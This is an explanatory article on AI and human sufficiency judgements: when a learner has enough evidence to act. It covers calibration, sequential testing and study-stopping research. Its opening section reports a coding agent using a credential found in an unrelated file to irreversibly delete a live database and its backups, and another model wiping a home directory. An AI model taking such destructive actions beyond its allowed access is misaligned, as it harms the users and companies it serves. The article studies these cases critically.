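# Can AI systems accurately judge when they have learned enough to act?

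## What does it mean to have learned enough to act?

A sufficiency judgement is a learner's judgement that it knows enough to act and that further learning isn't worthwhile. A student makes one when closing the textbook the night before an exam, and a doctor makes one when settling on a diagnosis without ordering another scan. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make the same judgement, or at least behave as if they do, each time they stop searching, testing or reasoning and give an answer or change a file. Psychologists study the human version as part of metacognition, which means assessing and regulating one's own thinking. AI researchers took up the word around 2023 and use it loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found that many papers use the word for little more than a model revising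 its own draft.

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files and running commands. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud host, in nine seconds. That block held both the live customer database and the recent backups.

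Railway later recovered the data. When Jer Crane, the founder, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had not read Railway's documentation on how storage behaves across environments and should have asked first. Information Age quotes it as saying, "I guessed instead of verifying." The explanation deserves some suspicion, since a model writes such text afterward to fit the conversation, and Live Science warns against mistaking it for understanding. The order of events is better evidence. By Crane's account, the agent issued an irreversible command without checking what it would destroy. Crane himself had not known that the backups shared a volume with the database, which was also in Railway's documentation.

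One deleted database is weak evidence of how often agents act too soon, because journalists pick the dramatic cases. More than one model has made this kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* that the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is more useful for estimating rates. The most common misbehaviour it recorded among state-of-the-art coding agents was failing to read a file the task depended on, or misreading it, before acting. This happened in 22% to 33% of code-writing cases, up to 67.5% of file-management cases and up to 98.5% of cases where the agent worked on the wider system. These figures combine agents that never opened the file with agents that misread it, and only the first group had stopped gathering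 evidence too early.

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) uses "premature commitment" to mean acting before examining the relevant evidence. For example, an edit can look sensible to an agent that has read only one function, even though reading the code that calls it would have changed the agent's judgment. "Premature stopping" is a more general term for ending the search while more evidence would still be worth the effort of getting it. Continuing to search once more evidence is no longer worth the effort is also an error, called "over-searching".

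### Three questions inside one

Suppose an assistant has read three of the ten files that describe a live system and has a change ready to make. Asking whether it is sure enough combines three separate questions: how likely the change is to be right, how much reading the other seven files would improve the decision, and how bad a wrong change would be.

An assistant's confidence does not determine whether it should gather more evidence. Say it is 60% confident because the outcome depends on how customers will behave next week. The seven files contain nothing about that, so reading them would waste time. Now say it is 95% confident, but one unread file lists every program that relies on the part it is about to change. Opening that file takes a second and could reverse the decision. The expected improvement in a decision from one more piece of evidence, before accounting for what it takes to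 obtain it, is called the value of information. This value is zero if the evidence could not change the decision, even when the assistant's confidence is low.

How much an agent needs to know before acting also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent can reasonably accept a one-in-twenty chance of misplacing a button on a test page, but it should stop and check if it has the same chance of deleting three months of bookings. Decision theory offers a way to weigh such harms against the effort of gathering more evidence. In the PocketOS case, even an agent with good grounds for 95% confidence should have read the documentation, because reading it would have taken little effort and the deletion was close to the worst thing the agent could do.

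Further work can make a model's answers much more accurate and still leave them too unreliable to act on. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved problems in science, programming and image reasoning and rated its confidence in each answer. A surrounding program used the ratings to decide when the model should try again. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where the model's first rating was low, and fell from 67% to 64% where it was high. The low-confidence problems were therefore worth another try, but the answers were still wrong more often than right afterward, so they were not yet safe to act on. The program gave the high-confidence problems far fewer retries, so these figures don't show how equal effort would have changed their accuracy.

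Most of the research concerns the chance of being right. Liu and colleagues found only limited work on whether a model can estimate how much more effort would help. This work suggested that models are poor at making that estimate and at deciding when to keep searching or move on.

### What counts as learning

A language model can learn through training, which makes lasting changes to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It can also learn from its context, the text it has before it while it works, such as worked examples, notes on earlier attempts, or a manual that someone pasted in. This doesn't change the weights, and whatever the model learned is lost with the context unless something saves it. Long reasoning before an answer is also a way of learning from context, since it gives the model more text to work from, but it adds no new facts from outside.

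A system can also gather evidence with tools, by searching the web, opening files, running tests or asking a person. The results enter the context, so the mechanism resembles the previous case, but here the system chooses what to look at next, and each look uses resources. One of these is space in the context, which holds a limited amount of text. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, notes that an agent may fill most of its context with raw files and have little room left for thinking about them. It also describes the opposite habit, in which the agent reads a file, forms a hypothesis and starts editing, anchored on whichever files it opened first.

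Most experiments on sufficiency concern context and tools, because an agent at work can choose to stop or continue at every step, whereas developers decide when training ends. The knowledge in a model's weights still matters, because the model has to judge whether it already knows something or needs to look it up. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, presumably knew plenty about cloud storage in general, but it needed to check how Railway's volumes behaved in April 2026.

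### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary comes from *Metamemory*, in which the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) divided a learner's mind into two levels. The object level remembers and solves problems, and the meta-level keeps a model of how that work is going. The meta-level gets information about the work through monitoring, and starts, continues or ends activities through control. Control alone gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so a system needs both, and the two are logically independent.

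In their account, a student preparing for an exam works in a loop. The student sets a standard of mastery for each item, judges their current mastery and stops if it meets the standard. Otherwise, the student sets aside more time and chooses a study method based on beliefs about how fast each method works for that kind of item. The parts of the loop roughly match the three questions above. Current mastery corresponds to the chance of being right, and the estimated speed of learning corresponds to the value of continuing. The standard depends on what the test demands, and so reflects the consequences of failure.

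A learner can fail at monitoring, which is judging what they know, or at control, which is deciding what to do given that judgment. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, use the example of a physician who must decide whether to treat a patient, look something up or refer the patient to a specialist. A physician who wrongly believes the case is routine has failed at monitoring, while one who knows the case is beyond them and treats it anyway has failed at control. People sometimes don't seek help even when their confidence is low, partly because asking takes time and can be embarrassing. The two physicians look alike from the outside, but they need different remedies, since better self-knowledge would not help the second.

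Language models show some sign of the same split. Cao and colleagues asked nine models to rate their chances on 100 problems, once before solving each and once after. (They call the later rating a judgement of learning, but psychologists use that term for a prediction about a future test and would call this a confidence judgement.) For most of the models, higher ratings went with more correct answers. Reasoning length was not consistently related to confidence across models. Anthropic's models often wrote less on problems where their ratings were high, while several models with downloadable weights wrote more. Cao and colleagues interpret this as monitoring without control, which is plausible but not the only reading. Writing little on a problem the model has no hope of solving is a sensible use of effort, and reasoning length alone cannot distinguish this from putting too little effort into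 a problem the model could solve.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, and measured how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, on tasks where nearly all of them were correct. Neither policy is useful for deciding which answers to act on. Keeping nearly everything might reflect a failure to notice errors or a failure to act on them.

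Another part of the battery let models ask for a hint before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both good at withdrawing their mistakes afterwards, answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli classes them as models that monitor but do not regulate. The scoring casts doubt on that classification. A correct answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, so a hint could raise the expected score only when the model's chance of success without it was below one half. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on this task, so answering directly nearly every time was close to its best policy, whatever it had noticed about its own knowledge. Whether a model is wrong to act without help depends on the stakes and on the penalty for getting help.

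### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers grade monitoring on calibration and discrimination, and a learner can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A physician who expects one in ten initial diagnoses to be wrong is well calibrated if one in ten is wrong. Discrimination, which psychologists call resolution, is the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that will succeed than to the cases that will fail. A physician who is more confident about diagnosing diabetes than thyroid disease, and is better at diagnosing diabetes, shows good discrimination. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that calibration can be measured only if the learner gives a probability. A rating like "somewhat confident" can't be compared with a success rate.

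The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, counting larger groups for more:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the ratings separate successes from failures completely, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

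A model that states 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 80 of them is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But because it gives every task the same confidence, its AUROC is 0.5, and its ratings don't show which 20 tasks it will get wrong. If a person can check only 20 tasks, the ratings won't help choose them, and a random choice will catch about four of the failures.

Another model might have the same 80 successes and 20 failures but state 60% confidence on each success and 50% on each failure. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.42, which is very poor. Anyone who has seen its record can still send every task rated 50% to a person and let the model do the rest without an error. Past results can be used to correct badly scaled ratings, but not to separate successes from failures if the model rates them all the same.

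Real models fall between these two. The scores below, from Cao and colleagues, are for confidence stated after answering, on the same 100 problems.

| Model | Discrimination (AUROC, higher is better) | Calibration error (ECE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.756 | 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.873 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 |
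| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 |

GPT-OSS was the best of these models at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its stated confidence was off by about 41 percentage points on average. A small statistical model fitted to its ratings and results reduced that error to about 6 points. The test's 100 problems are too few to distinguish the AUROC scores near 0.75. Calibration error also depends on how hard the problems are. Accuracy across the nine models ranged from 4% to 58%, with Sonnet the highest, and a model that is highly confident on every problem will have a much larger calibration error at 4% accuracy than at 58%.

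Calibration matters more when deciding whether a system is good enough to use on a class of tasks, and discrimination matters more when deciding which tasks to hold back for checking. Neither measures how well the system judges whether more evidence would help, because both compare its confidence with whether the answer it gave was correct. To test that judgement, an experimenter has to let the system stop, then make it continue from the same point and see whether the extra reading changes the result.

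## When should an ideal learner stop learning?

An ideal learner stops when the expected gain from more evidence is no longer worth the time and other resources needed to get it. This is easiest to see in a case small enough to calculate.

Suppose an assistant has to delete whichever of two storage volumes, A and B, is obsolete. It knows the other is live, and it starts with no reason to favour either. It can run checks that each point to the obsolete volume 80% of the time and to the live one otherwise, with independent errors. Deleting the wrong volume would create 20 hours of repair work. Handing the decision to a colleague who knows the answer takes one hour.

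If the assistant's confidence that A is obsolete is p, deleting A loses an expected 20 × (1 − p) hours. The confidence must be above 95% for this to be less than the one hour for handing over.

Each check updates p by Bayes' rule. A check that points to A is four times as likely if A is obsolete as if B is, so it multiplies the odds on A by four, and a check that points to B divides them by four. Only the lead, the difference between the two counts, matters, so five checks for A and three for B count the same as two for A and none for B. A lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94.1%, which is just too low to act on. A lead of three gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

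### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard method fixed the number of test firings in advance, for example at 1,000. In *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Coleman recounts a Navy captain's objection that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, of the government's Statistical Research Group, could not turn that remark into a method, so they took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

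Wald's answer was the sequential probability ratio test, which he set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After every observation, the investigator divides the probability of all the results so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. If this likelihood ratio rises above an upper bound, the investigator stops and accepts the first hypothesis. If it falls below a lower bound, the investigator stops and accepts the second. Otherwise, the investigator takes another observation. The bounds depend on how often the investigator is willing to be wrong, which Wald left to the investigator to choose in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945).

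If the assistant accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction, Wald's formula puts the bounds at 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. A lead of two gives a ratio of only 16, but a lead of three gives 64, so the assistant stops at three. It is then wrong one time in 65 and needs 4.8 checks on average. A majority vote over a fixed number of checks would need 11 to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that for a choice between two exactly specified hypotheses, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

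### What is one more check worth?

Wald's test takes the acceptable error rates as given. To set them, the assistant has to compare the effort a check takes with the losses it could prevent.

Suppose a check takes 0.1 hours and the lead stands at two. Handing over now loses 1 hour, and deleting now has an expected loss of 1.18 hours. The next check will agree with the lead with probability 13/17, which raises the assistant's confidence to 98.5% and lowers the expected loss from deleting to 0.31 hours. It will disagree with probability 4/17, which returns the assistant's confidence to 80%, and the assistant can then hand over and lose 1 hour. Checking first therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 + (13/17 × 0.31) + (4/17 × 1), or about 0.57 hours. The value of the information is the expected saving compared with handing over now, before subtracting the time the check takes. This is about 0.53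 hours, far more than the 0.1 hours needed for the check.

The same calculation undervalues the first check. One check can raise confidence only to 80%, and the assistant would hand over at 80% just as it would at 50%. Because the check alone cannot change the decision, the calculation gives it a value of zero, and an assistant that looks only one step ahead will hand over without running any checks. But the first check also helps the assistant decide whether to run a second, and the calculation leaves this out. *The Value of Sequential Information* argues more generally that when a decision-maker can gather evidence piece by piece, the first piece is worth more if others can follow.

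The full solution has to work backwards from every point the checks might lead to. Coleman does this with a Bellman equation, which defines the lowest expected loss from a given state in terms of the states that could come next. With the option of handing over added, the assistant's equation is

J(p) = min{ 20(1 − p), 20p, 1, 0.1 + E[J(p′)] }

Here J(p) is the lowest expected loss at confidence p. The four terms are the losses from deleting A, deleting B, handing over, and running another check and then continuing in the best way from the new confidence p′. Solving it gives these losses, in hours:

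| Lead | Confidence | Delete now | Hand over now | Check again, then continue in the best way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 80% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

So the ideal assistant keeps checking after it passes 95%. That threshold shows only when deleting is better than handing over, and at a lead of three, another check is still slightly better than either. At a lead of four, the entire remaining expected loss is 0.08 hours, less than the 0.1 hours a check takes, so no further check could be worth running. But if each check took 0.2 hours, the ideal assistant would hand over without running any.

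Researchers have begun to build this reasoning into AI agents that can ask their users questions. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language model agents weighed the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it, in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best confidence thresholds and other rules hand-tuned for each task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts penalties for the question and the answer from the expected reward, and assumes that the agent will act straight after the answer. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a later one, as the first check is here. Dropping the assumption is hard because, as Liu, Qu and colleagues note in *CaRT*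 (2025), the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

### The right rule with the wrong self-assessment

Now suppose the assistant believes its checks are 90% accurate when they are really 80% accurate. It follows the simple rule of deleting once its confidence passes 95%. By its reckoning, each check multiplies the odds by nine, so after two that agree it calculates odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence, and deletes the volume. The true figure is 94.1%, so it will delete a live volume one time in 17 rather than the one time in 82 it expects.

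The 95% threshold was right for the hours at stake, and the assistant applied it correctly. It failed at monitoring because it misjudged how good its evidence was. Counting the time for checks, it loses an average of 1.47 hours per decision, so it would do better to skip the checks and ask its colleague every time. More careful planning would reduce the loss but not remove the error. If the assistant solved the full equation with the same false belief, it would stop at a lead of three, one short of the ideal.

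The assistant could discover the mistake without learning which volume was obsolete. Two checks disagree 32% of the time if each is 80% accurate, but only 18% if each is 90% accurate. An assistant that kept count would eventually see that its checks disagreed more often than expected. This works only if the checks' errors are independent. If both checks read the same outdated label, they always agree, and the second adds no information.

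### Stopping when the result looks good

The assistant reviews its evidence after every check and stops when the result is strong enough. In conventional statistics, doing this carelessly produces false findings. A result is significant at the 5% level if data at least that extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. That 5% applies to a single test of a sample whose size the researcher fixed beforehand. A researcher who tests the data as they accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, has several chances to get a false positive, so the overall risk is higher.

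*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the false positive rates for a trial of two equally good treatments. The rate is 5% if researchers check the results once, 8% if they check twice, 14% for five checks and 19% for ten. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive, but checks within one trial share most of their data, so their errors overlap. With 100 checks the rate reaches 37%, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports 37.6% from a simulation. The rate approaches 100% as the number of checks keeps growing.

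Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Of these, 33 had looked at results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. He proposed fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. With five looks, requiring significance at the 1.58% level at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. He applied this method to a lymphoma trial whose fifth analysis favoured one drug combination. The difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter one, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

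Wald's test also lets the assistant check the evidence after every observation. Its error rates still hold because the test stops only when the likelihood ratio reaches a fixed threshold. If B is the obsolete volume, the chance that the evidence for A will ever reach a ratio of 64 is 1 in 64, however long the assistant continues.

Bayesians go further and argue that the reason for stopping has no bearing on what the data show. Two researchers with identical data should draw the same conclusion, even if one planned the sample size and the other stopped on seeing a good result. Leonard Savage defended this view in a 1959 discussion reproduced in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (2021). Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, objected that people would be misled if they didn't know an investigator had deliberately stopped at a striking result. He asked whether an investigator who kept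 collecting data could lead a Bayesian to any conclusion, just as with significance tests.

Savage replied with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An investigator who wants to prove that it is mostly red draws balls, putting each one back, until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10, which takes three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that the investigator never reaches that ratio is 26/27, because the draws favour the truth on average.

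The two approaches can disagree about the same data. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) gives a formula for comparing "no effect" with an effect of unknown size, starting from even odds. For a barely significant result, the formula gives odds of about 3 to 2 against a real effect after 100 observations, and about 15 to 1 against after 10,000. A researcher who waits for significance can therefore end up with data that a Bayesian would say favour no effect.

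The same paper also shows that Savage's reply holds only if the Bayesian's starting probabilities describe the world well. In simulations, de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect at one plausible value and stopped sampling as soon as the calculated odds reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. When sampling stopped early, the calculated odds were on average clearly higher than the true ones. With a fixed sample size, the mismatch was much smaller. The assistant that trusted its checks too much has a similar problem. Stopping at a chosen level of confidence is safe if that confidence is accurate, but otherwise it makes errors in the starting assumptions matter more.

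### Where the standard breaks down

Everything so far assumes the learner's list of hypotheses is complete. Suppose instead that both volumes are live and the checks point to A or B at random. The lead will still eventually reach three, after nine checks on average, and the assistant will then be 98.5% confident in a deletion that is certain to be wrong. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list, and the list doesn't include the possibility that both volumes are live. The shared storage volume at PocketOS was also missing from the founder's list.

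The statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty in the discussion with Savage. He accepted that the reason for stopping is irrelevant when the investigator is choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but not when the question is whether the data fit a single hypothesis and nobody has spelled out the alternatives. His example was someone who vows to keep testing for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would look at how long it took, since a very long run would make the result weak evidence. The assistant can also use the length of its run. If one volume really is obsolete, the lead reaches three after about five checks on average, so a much longer run is a reason to doubt the list. Savage thought the alternatives in the telepathy case were clear enough, but he agreed that people are often vague about the possibilities.

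A learner may also be unable to tell how good its tests are. Some systems ask a language model the same question many times and stop once one answer dominates. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop, and *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses a Bayesian rule. Both can save much computation, but they measure how consistently the model gives an answer. If the model has learned something false, extra samples will make the false answer look more secure, because they all come from the same model.

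The hardest part may be estimating how bad each outcome would be. If a wrong deletion wasted 10 hours instead of 20, the threshold for acting rather than handing over would be 90% confidence, and a lead of two would be enough. If it wasted 200 hours, the threshold would be 99.5%, and the assistant would need a lead of four. Few people could say whether losing three months of customer bookings is ten or a hundred times as bad as interrupting a colleague, and the loss may fall on customers who have no say in the choice.

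Experimenters can avoid this problem by building tasks in which they set the costs. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent has to make a plan from incomplete records and can question a simulated operator who holds the missing facts. Because the task is an optimisation problem, a solver can calculate how much each missing fact matters to the plan, and the researchers can check whether the agent asked for the facts that mattered. An agent working on a company's live systems has no such solver, and has to estimate both the costs and the value of what it has not yet read.

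## Do people stop studying too early, and why?

People who control their own study often stop while more of it would still help them. Psychologists measure this by letting some learners decide when to stop, making others continue, and giving everyone the same test. If those who could stop score lower, stopping hurt their performance, but they may still have been right to stop if they had a better use for the time. The most informative experiments address this by fixing the study time or by paying learners for each item they remember.

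### Dropping flashcards

In *Optimizing self-regulated study*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) gave 60 Columbia University students a fixed ten minutes to study each of two lists of 20 English words with their Swahili translations. A computer showed the pairs in rotation like flashcards, with the English word first. For one list, students could drop any card they no longer wanted to see, which left more time for the rest. For the other list, they had to keep every card. Students who dropped all their cards could not finish early and had to look at a blank screen until the ten minutes were up.

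The students dropped about 14 of the 20 cards on average, and they later remembered fewer words from that list than from the one they studied without dropping cards. Much of the loss came from the 26 students who dropped every card before the time ran out. The other 34 remembered 33% of the words with dropping and 36% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Dropping cards gave these students more time for the words they kept, but it did not help them remember more.

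Kornell and Bjork then tested whether students were misjudging what they knew. In a second experiment, with 112 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), about half the students gave a judgement of learning whenever they dropped a card. This was a prediction of the chance that they would remember the word later in the session. The predictions averaged 51%, and the students remembered 56% of the words. Their ratings also distinguished fairly well between words they would remember and words they would forget. The students therefore judged their learning accurately but used those judgements poorly, because on average they dropped cards when they thought they had about an even chance of forgetting them.

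Most of the students, 79%, said they had dropped cards that were easy or that they already knew. They remembered 62% of the words both with dropping and without. The rest had dropped hard words, or a mixture of hard and easy ones, giving up on words they had time to learn. They remembered 52% of the words with dropping and 70% without.

In a third experiment, 25 students typed each answer before seeing the correct one, so Kornell and Bjork could count how often a student had recalled a word before dropping it. They analysed the 22 students who said they dropped easy or known cards. Before dropping a card, these students had answered it correctly at most once in three-quarters of cases, and not at all in 13%. On the final test, they remembered 19% of the words they had dropped after no correct answers, 62% after one and 88% after two. These figures may exaggerate the value of a second correct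 answer, because the students chose when to drop each word and the words in the three groups may have differed in difficulty.

In a fourth experiment, the computer dropped cards for some students instead of letting them choose, after one correct answer in one group and after two in another. Dropping cards after one correct answer lowered scores compared with keeping every card, while dropping them after two made no reliable difference. Only 8 and 16 students remained in these groups after Kornell and Bjork excluded anyone who ran out of cards, so this is weak evidence that two correct answers are enough.

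Dropping a word can hurt recall much more when the test is a week away. In *Metacognitive Control and Strategy Selection*, Karpicke (2009) had 30 students learn 40 Swahili words with their English translations. Once a student recalled a pair correctly, the computer removed it, showed it twice more for study or tested it twice more, depending on the student's group. A week later, the students recalled 35% of the pairs if the computer had removed them, 39% if it had shown them again and 78% if it had tested them again. A student who thinks of further study as rereading is therefore roughly right to expect little from it, but overlooks the benefit of further testing.

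Karpicke then let 42 other students choose among the same three options for each pair, and told them to aim for the highest score on a test a week later. They removed 60% of the pairs, asked for more tests on 25% and restudied 15%. Ten students removed every pair. On the final test, the students recalled 35% of the pairs they had removed and 72% of those they had kept testing. This gap could reflect which pairs they chose to test, but it closely matches the gap in the first experiment, where students had no choice.

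### Stopping before the end of a list

A student using flashcards sees every item at least once before dropping it. Murayama, Blake and colleagues (2016), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, studied the decision to stop taking in new material. They showed 73 UCLA students three lists of 50 words, at two seconds a word, and paid them 10 cents for each word they recalled. Half the students could end a list at any point by clicking a box, and on average 62% of them did. The group with this option recalled 7.11 words per list, compared with 8.96 for the group that saw every list to the end.

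Because the students were paid for each word they recalled, we can check whether stopping early was worth the time it saved. The average stopping point was word 33, counting students who never stopped as stopping at word 50. Students with the option to stop therefore saved about 34 seconds per list, but they recalled 1.85 fewer words, worth 18.5 cents. At that rate, watching the rest of the list paid about $19 an hour. A bored student might still have preferred to stop, but the instructions were to recall as many words as possible.

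Seeing fewer words is a more likely cause of the students' lower recall than being distracted by deciding when to stop. Murayama and colleagues paired each student who could choose when to stop with another who saw the same number of words but had no decision to make. The two groups recalled 7.58 and 8.04 words, which is not a reliable difference.

Most people seem to hold the belief behind this choice before they see any words. When Murayama and colleagues only described the task to 108 people online, 59% of those offered the option to stop early said they would. The group offered the option expected to recall 16.2 words, and a group without it expected 14.8. Both predictions were far too high, and neither reflected the advantage of seeing the whole list.

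The belief may come from the fact that people usually recall a higher proportion of a short list than of a long one. In the first experiment, students who could stop early recalled about 22% of the words they saw, and the others recalled 18%. But the students were paid for the number of words they recalled, and they recalled more from the full list.

In *Should I Keep Studying?*, Krogulska, Golik and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 64 students and 64 people aged 60 to 85. If people stop because they feel overloaded, the older group should have stopped more often and earlier, since memory tends to weaken with age. On average, 58% of the students and 68% of the older participants stopped when they could, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both age groups, participants who could stop recalled an average of 7.92 words, compared with 9.62 for those who could not. The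 older participants recalled about half as many words as the students, but the option to stop reduced recall by about the same number of words in both groups.

In another experiment, Krogulska and colleagues gave everyone two lists that they could stop and two that they could not. Participants recalled an average of 9.19 words from the lists they had to see in full and 7.31 from the lists they could stop. Half the participants studied the full lists first, so they knew how long the lists were and had already tried to recall them, but they stopped just as often as those who studied the full lists later. Older participants stopped earlier this time, at word 27 on average compared with word 33 for younger participants, so a feeling of overload may add to the mistaken belief.

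### Stopping when learning seems to stall

In the loop that Nelson and Narens described, a student keeps studying an item until it reaches a chosen standard of mastery. An item that is too hard to learn never reaches that standard, so according to this model the student would study it forever.

Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed a different stopping rule, based on how fast people seem to themselves to be learning. If J(t) is a student's judgement of how well they have learned an item after studying it for time t, the felt rate of learning is the slope, dJ/dt. In their model, the student stops when this rate approaches zero or some other low cut-off, which is higher when time is short or easier items are waiting. Students don't need to calculate the rate, because they experience a high one as interest and a low one as boredom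 or frustration.

Metcalfe and Kornell compare this to an animal that leaves a feeding place when it starts finding less food there. The rule also resembles the ideal learner's, because both depend on how much further study would add. A student who knows little but is making no progress should move on, and so should one who has mastered the item.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on how much progress the student feels while studying. A student who repeats a Swahili word five times in a row will soon stop noticing any improvement, and a sixth repetition may well be useless. Yet the student may forget the word by next week, and another attempt tomorrow could help a lot. Metcalfe and Kornell recognise this and say that the student should return to the item later. So a feeling of stalled progress can justify switching to something else without justifying dropping the item for good. The assistant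 that looked only one check ahead made a similar mistake, because it ignored what a later check could add.

### Judging knowledge by how easily it comes

If people stop studying when they feel they have learned enough, their decision is only as accurate as that feeling. According to research reviewed by Fraundorf and colleagues, people infer how strong a memory is from cues, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how much related information comes with it, because they cannot observe its strength directly. The psychologist Asher Koriat found some of the clearest evidence for this using hard questions on which most people give the same wrong answer. On these questions, the answers people were more confident about were less likely to be correct, which could not happen if confidence directly measured what they knew.

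The most studied cue is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in or recalls something. Fraundorf and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged that they had learned words better when the words were in larger type or played more loudly, although neither change improved their memory. In a search task, people also felt surer that they would retain information when the web pages loaded faster. Some of these effects may come from an explicit belief, for instance that large type is easier to remember, but fluency affects judgements even when people hold no such belief.

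Ease of recall is often a good guide, which is presumably why people rely on it. In Karpicke's first experiment, students remembered 55% of the pairs they had at first recalled quickly and 45% of those they had recalled slowly, and they gave the quickly recalled pairs higher ratings. But their ratings had almost no relation to a more useful cue, the number of rounds a pair took to learn. Pairs that took more rounds were much more likely to be forgotten a week later, except when students had kept testing themselves.

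Learners who judge their progress by how easy studying feels can also end up avoiding methods that work. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Perceiving effort as poor learning* that learners take the effort a study method requires as a sign that they are learning badly. Recalling a word takes more effort than rereading it, and mixing several kinds of problem takes more effort than finishing one kind before starting the next. Learners tend to rate the harder method in each pair as less effective and choose the easier one, even though the harder one often leads to better memory. A student who stops when progress seems slow may therefore abandon the more useful method first.

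Looking things up can also lead people to overestimate what they know themselves. Several of the experiments that Fraundorf and colleagues review found this effect in people who had just used the internet, although the result has not always replicated. The error does little harm if people can use the same sources when they have to act, but it matters in a closed-book exam.

### Expecting memory to stay the same

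Kornell and Bjork found that students' predictions for dropped cards were accurate on a test in the same session. Karpicke's students rated the pairs they removed at 85% on average, but recalled only 35% of them a week later. The delay before the test is one obvious difference between the two studies.

People tend to treat present knowledge as if it will last, which psychologists call the stability bias. Fraundorf and colleagues describe work by Koriat and others in which people who predicted how much they would remember after a year gave about the same answer as people who predicted for a week. People know that memories fade, but the participants took the delay into account only when the question used the word "forgetting".

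Karpicke's students seem to have had the same trouble using what they knew. After each pair, they rated how likely they were to recall it in the future, with no date given. At the end of the session, Karpicke asked how many of the 40 pairs they would recall in one week. On average, they predicted 46% and recalled 46%. Individual students were less accurate, since those who predicted higher scores were only somewhat more likely to get them. But as a group, they expected to forget more than half of the list after removing most of the pairs, one at a time, as though they would remember them.

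People also underestimate how much they can still learn. Kornell and Bjork cite their earlier experiment in which people predicted nearly the same score whether they would study once or four times, although studying four times made a large difference. This may be why a fifth of their students dropped hard words they had time to learn. People who expect their memory to stay as it is would see no reason to keep studying either the easy words they already know or the hard words they don't.

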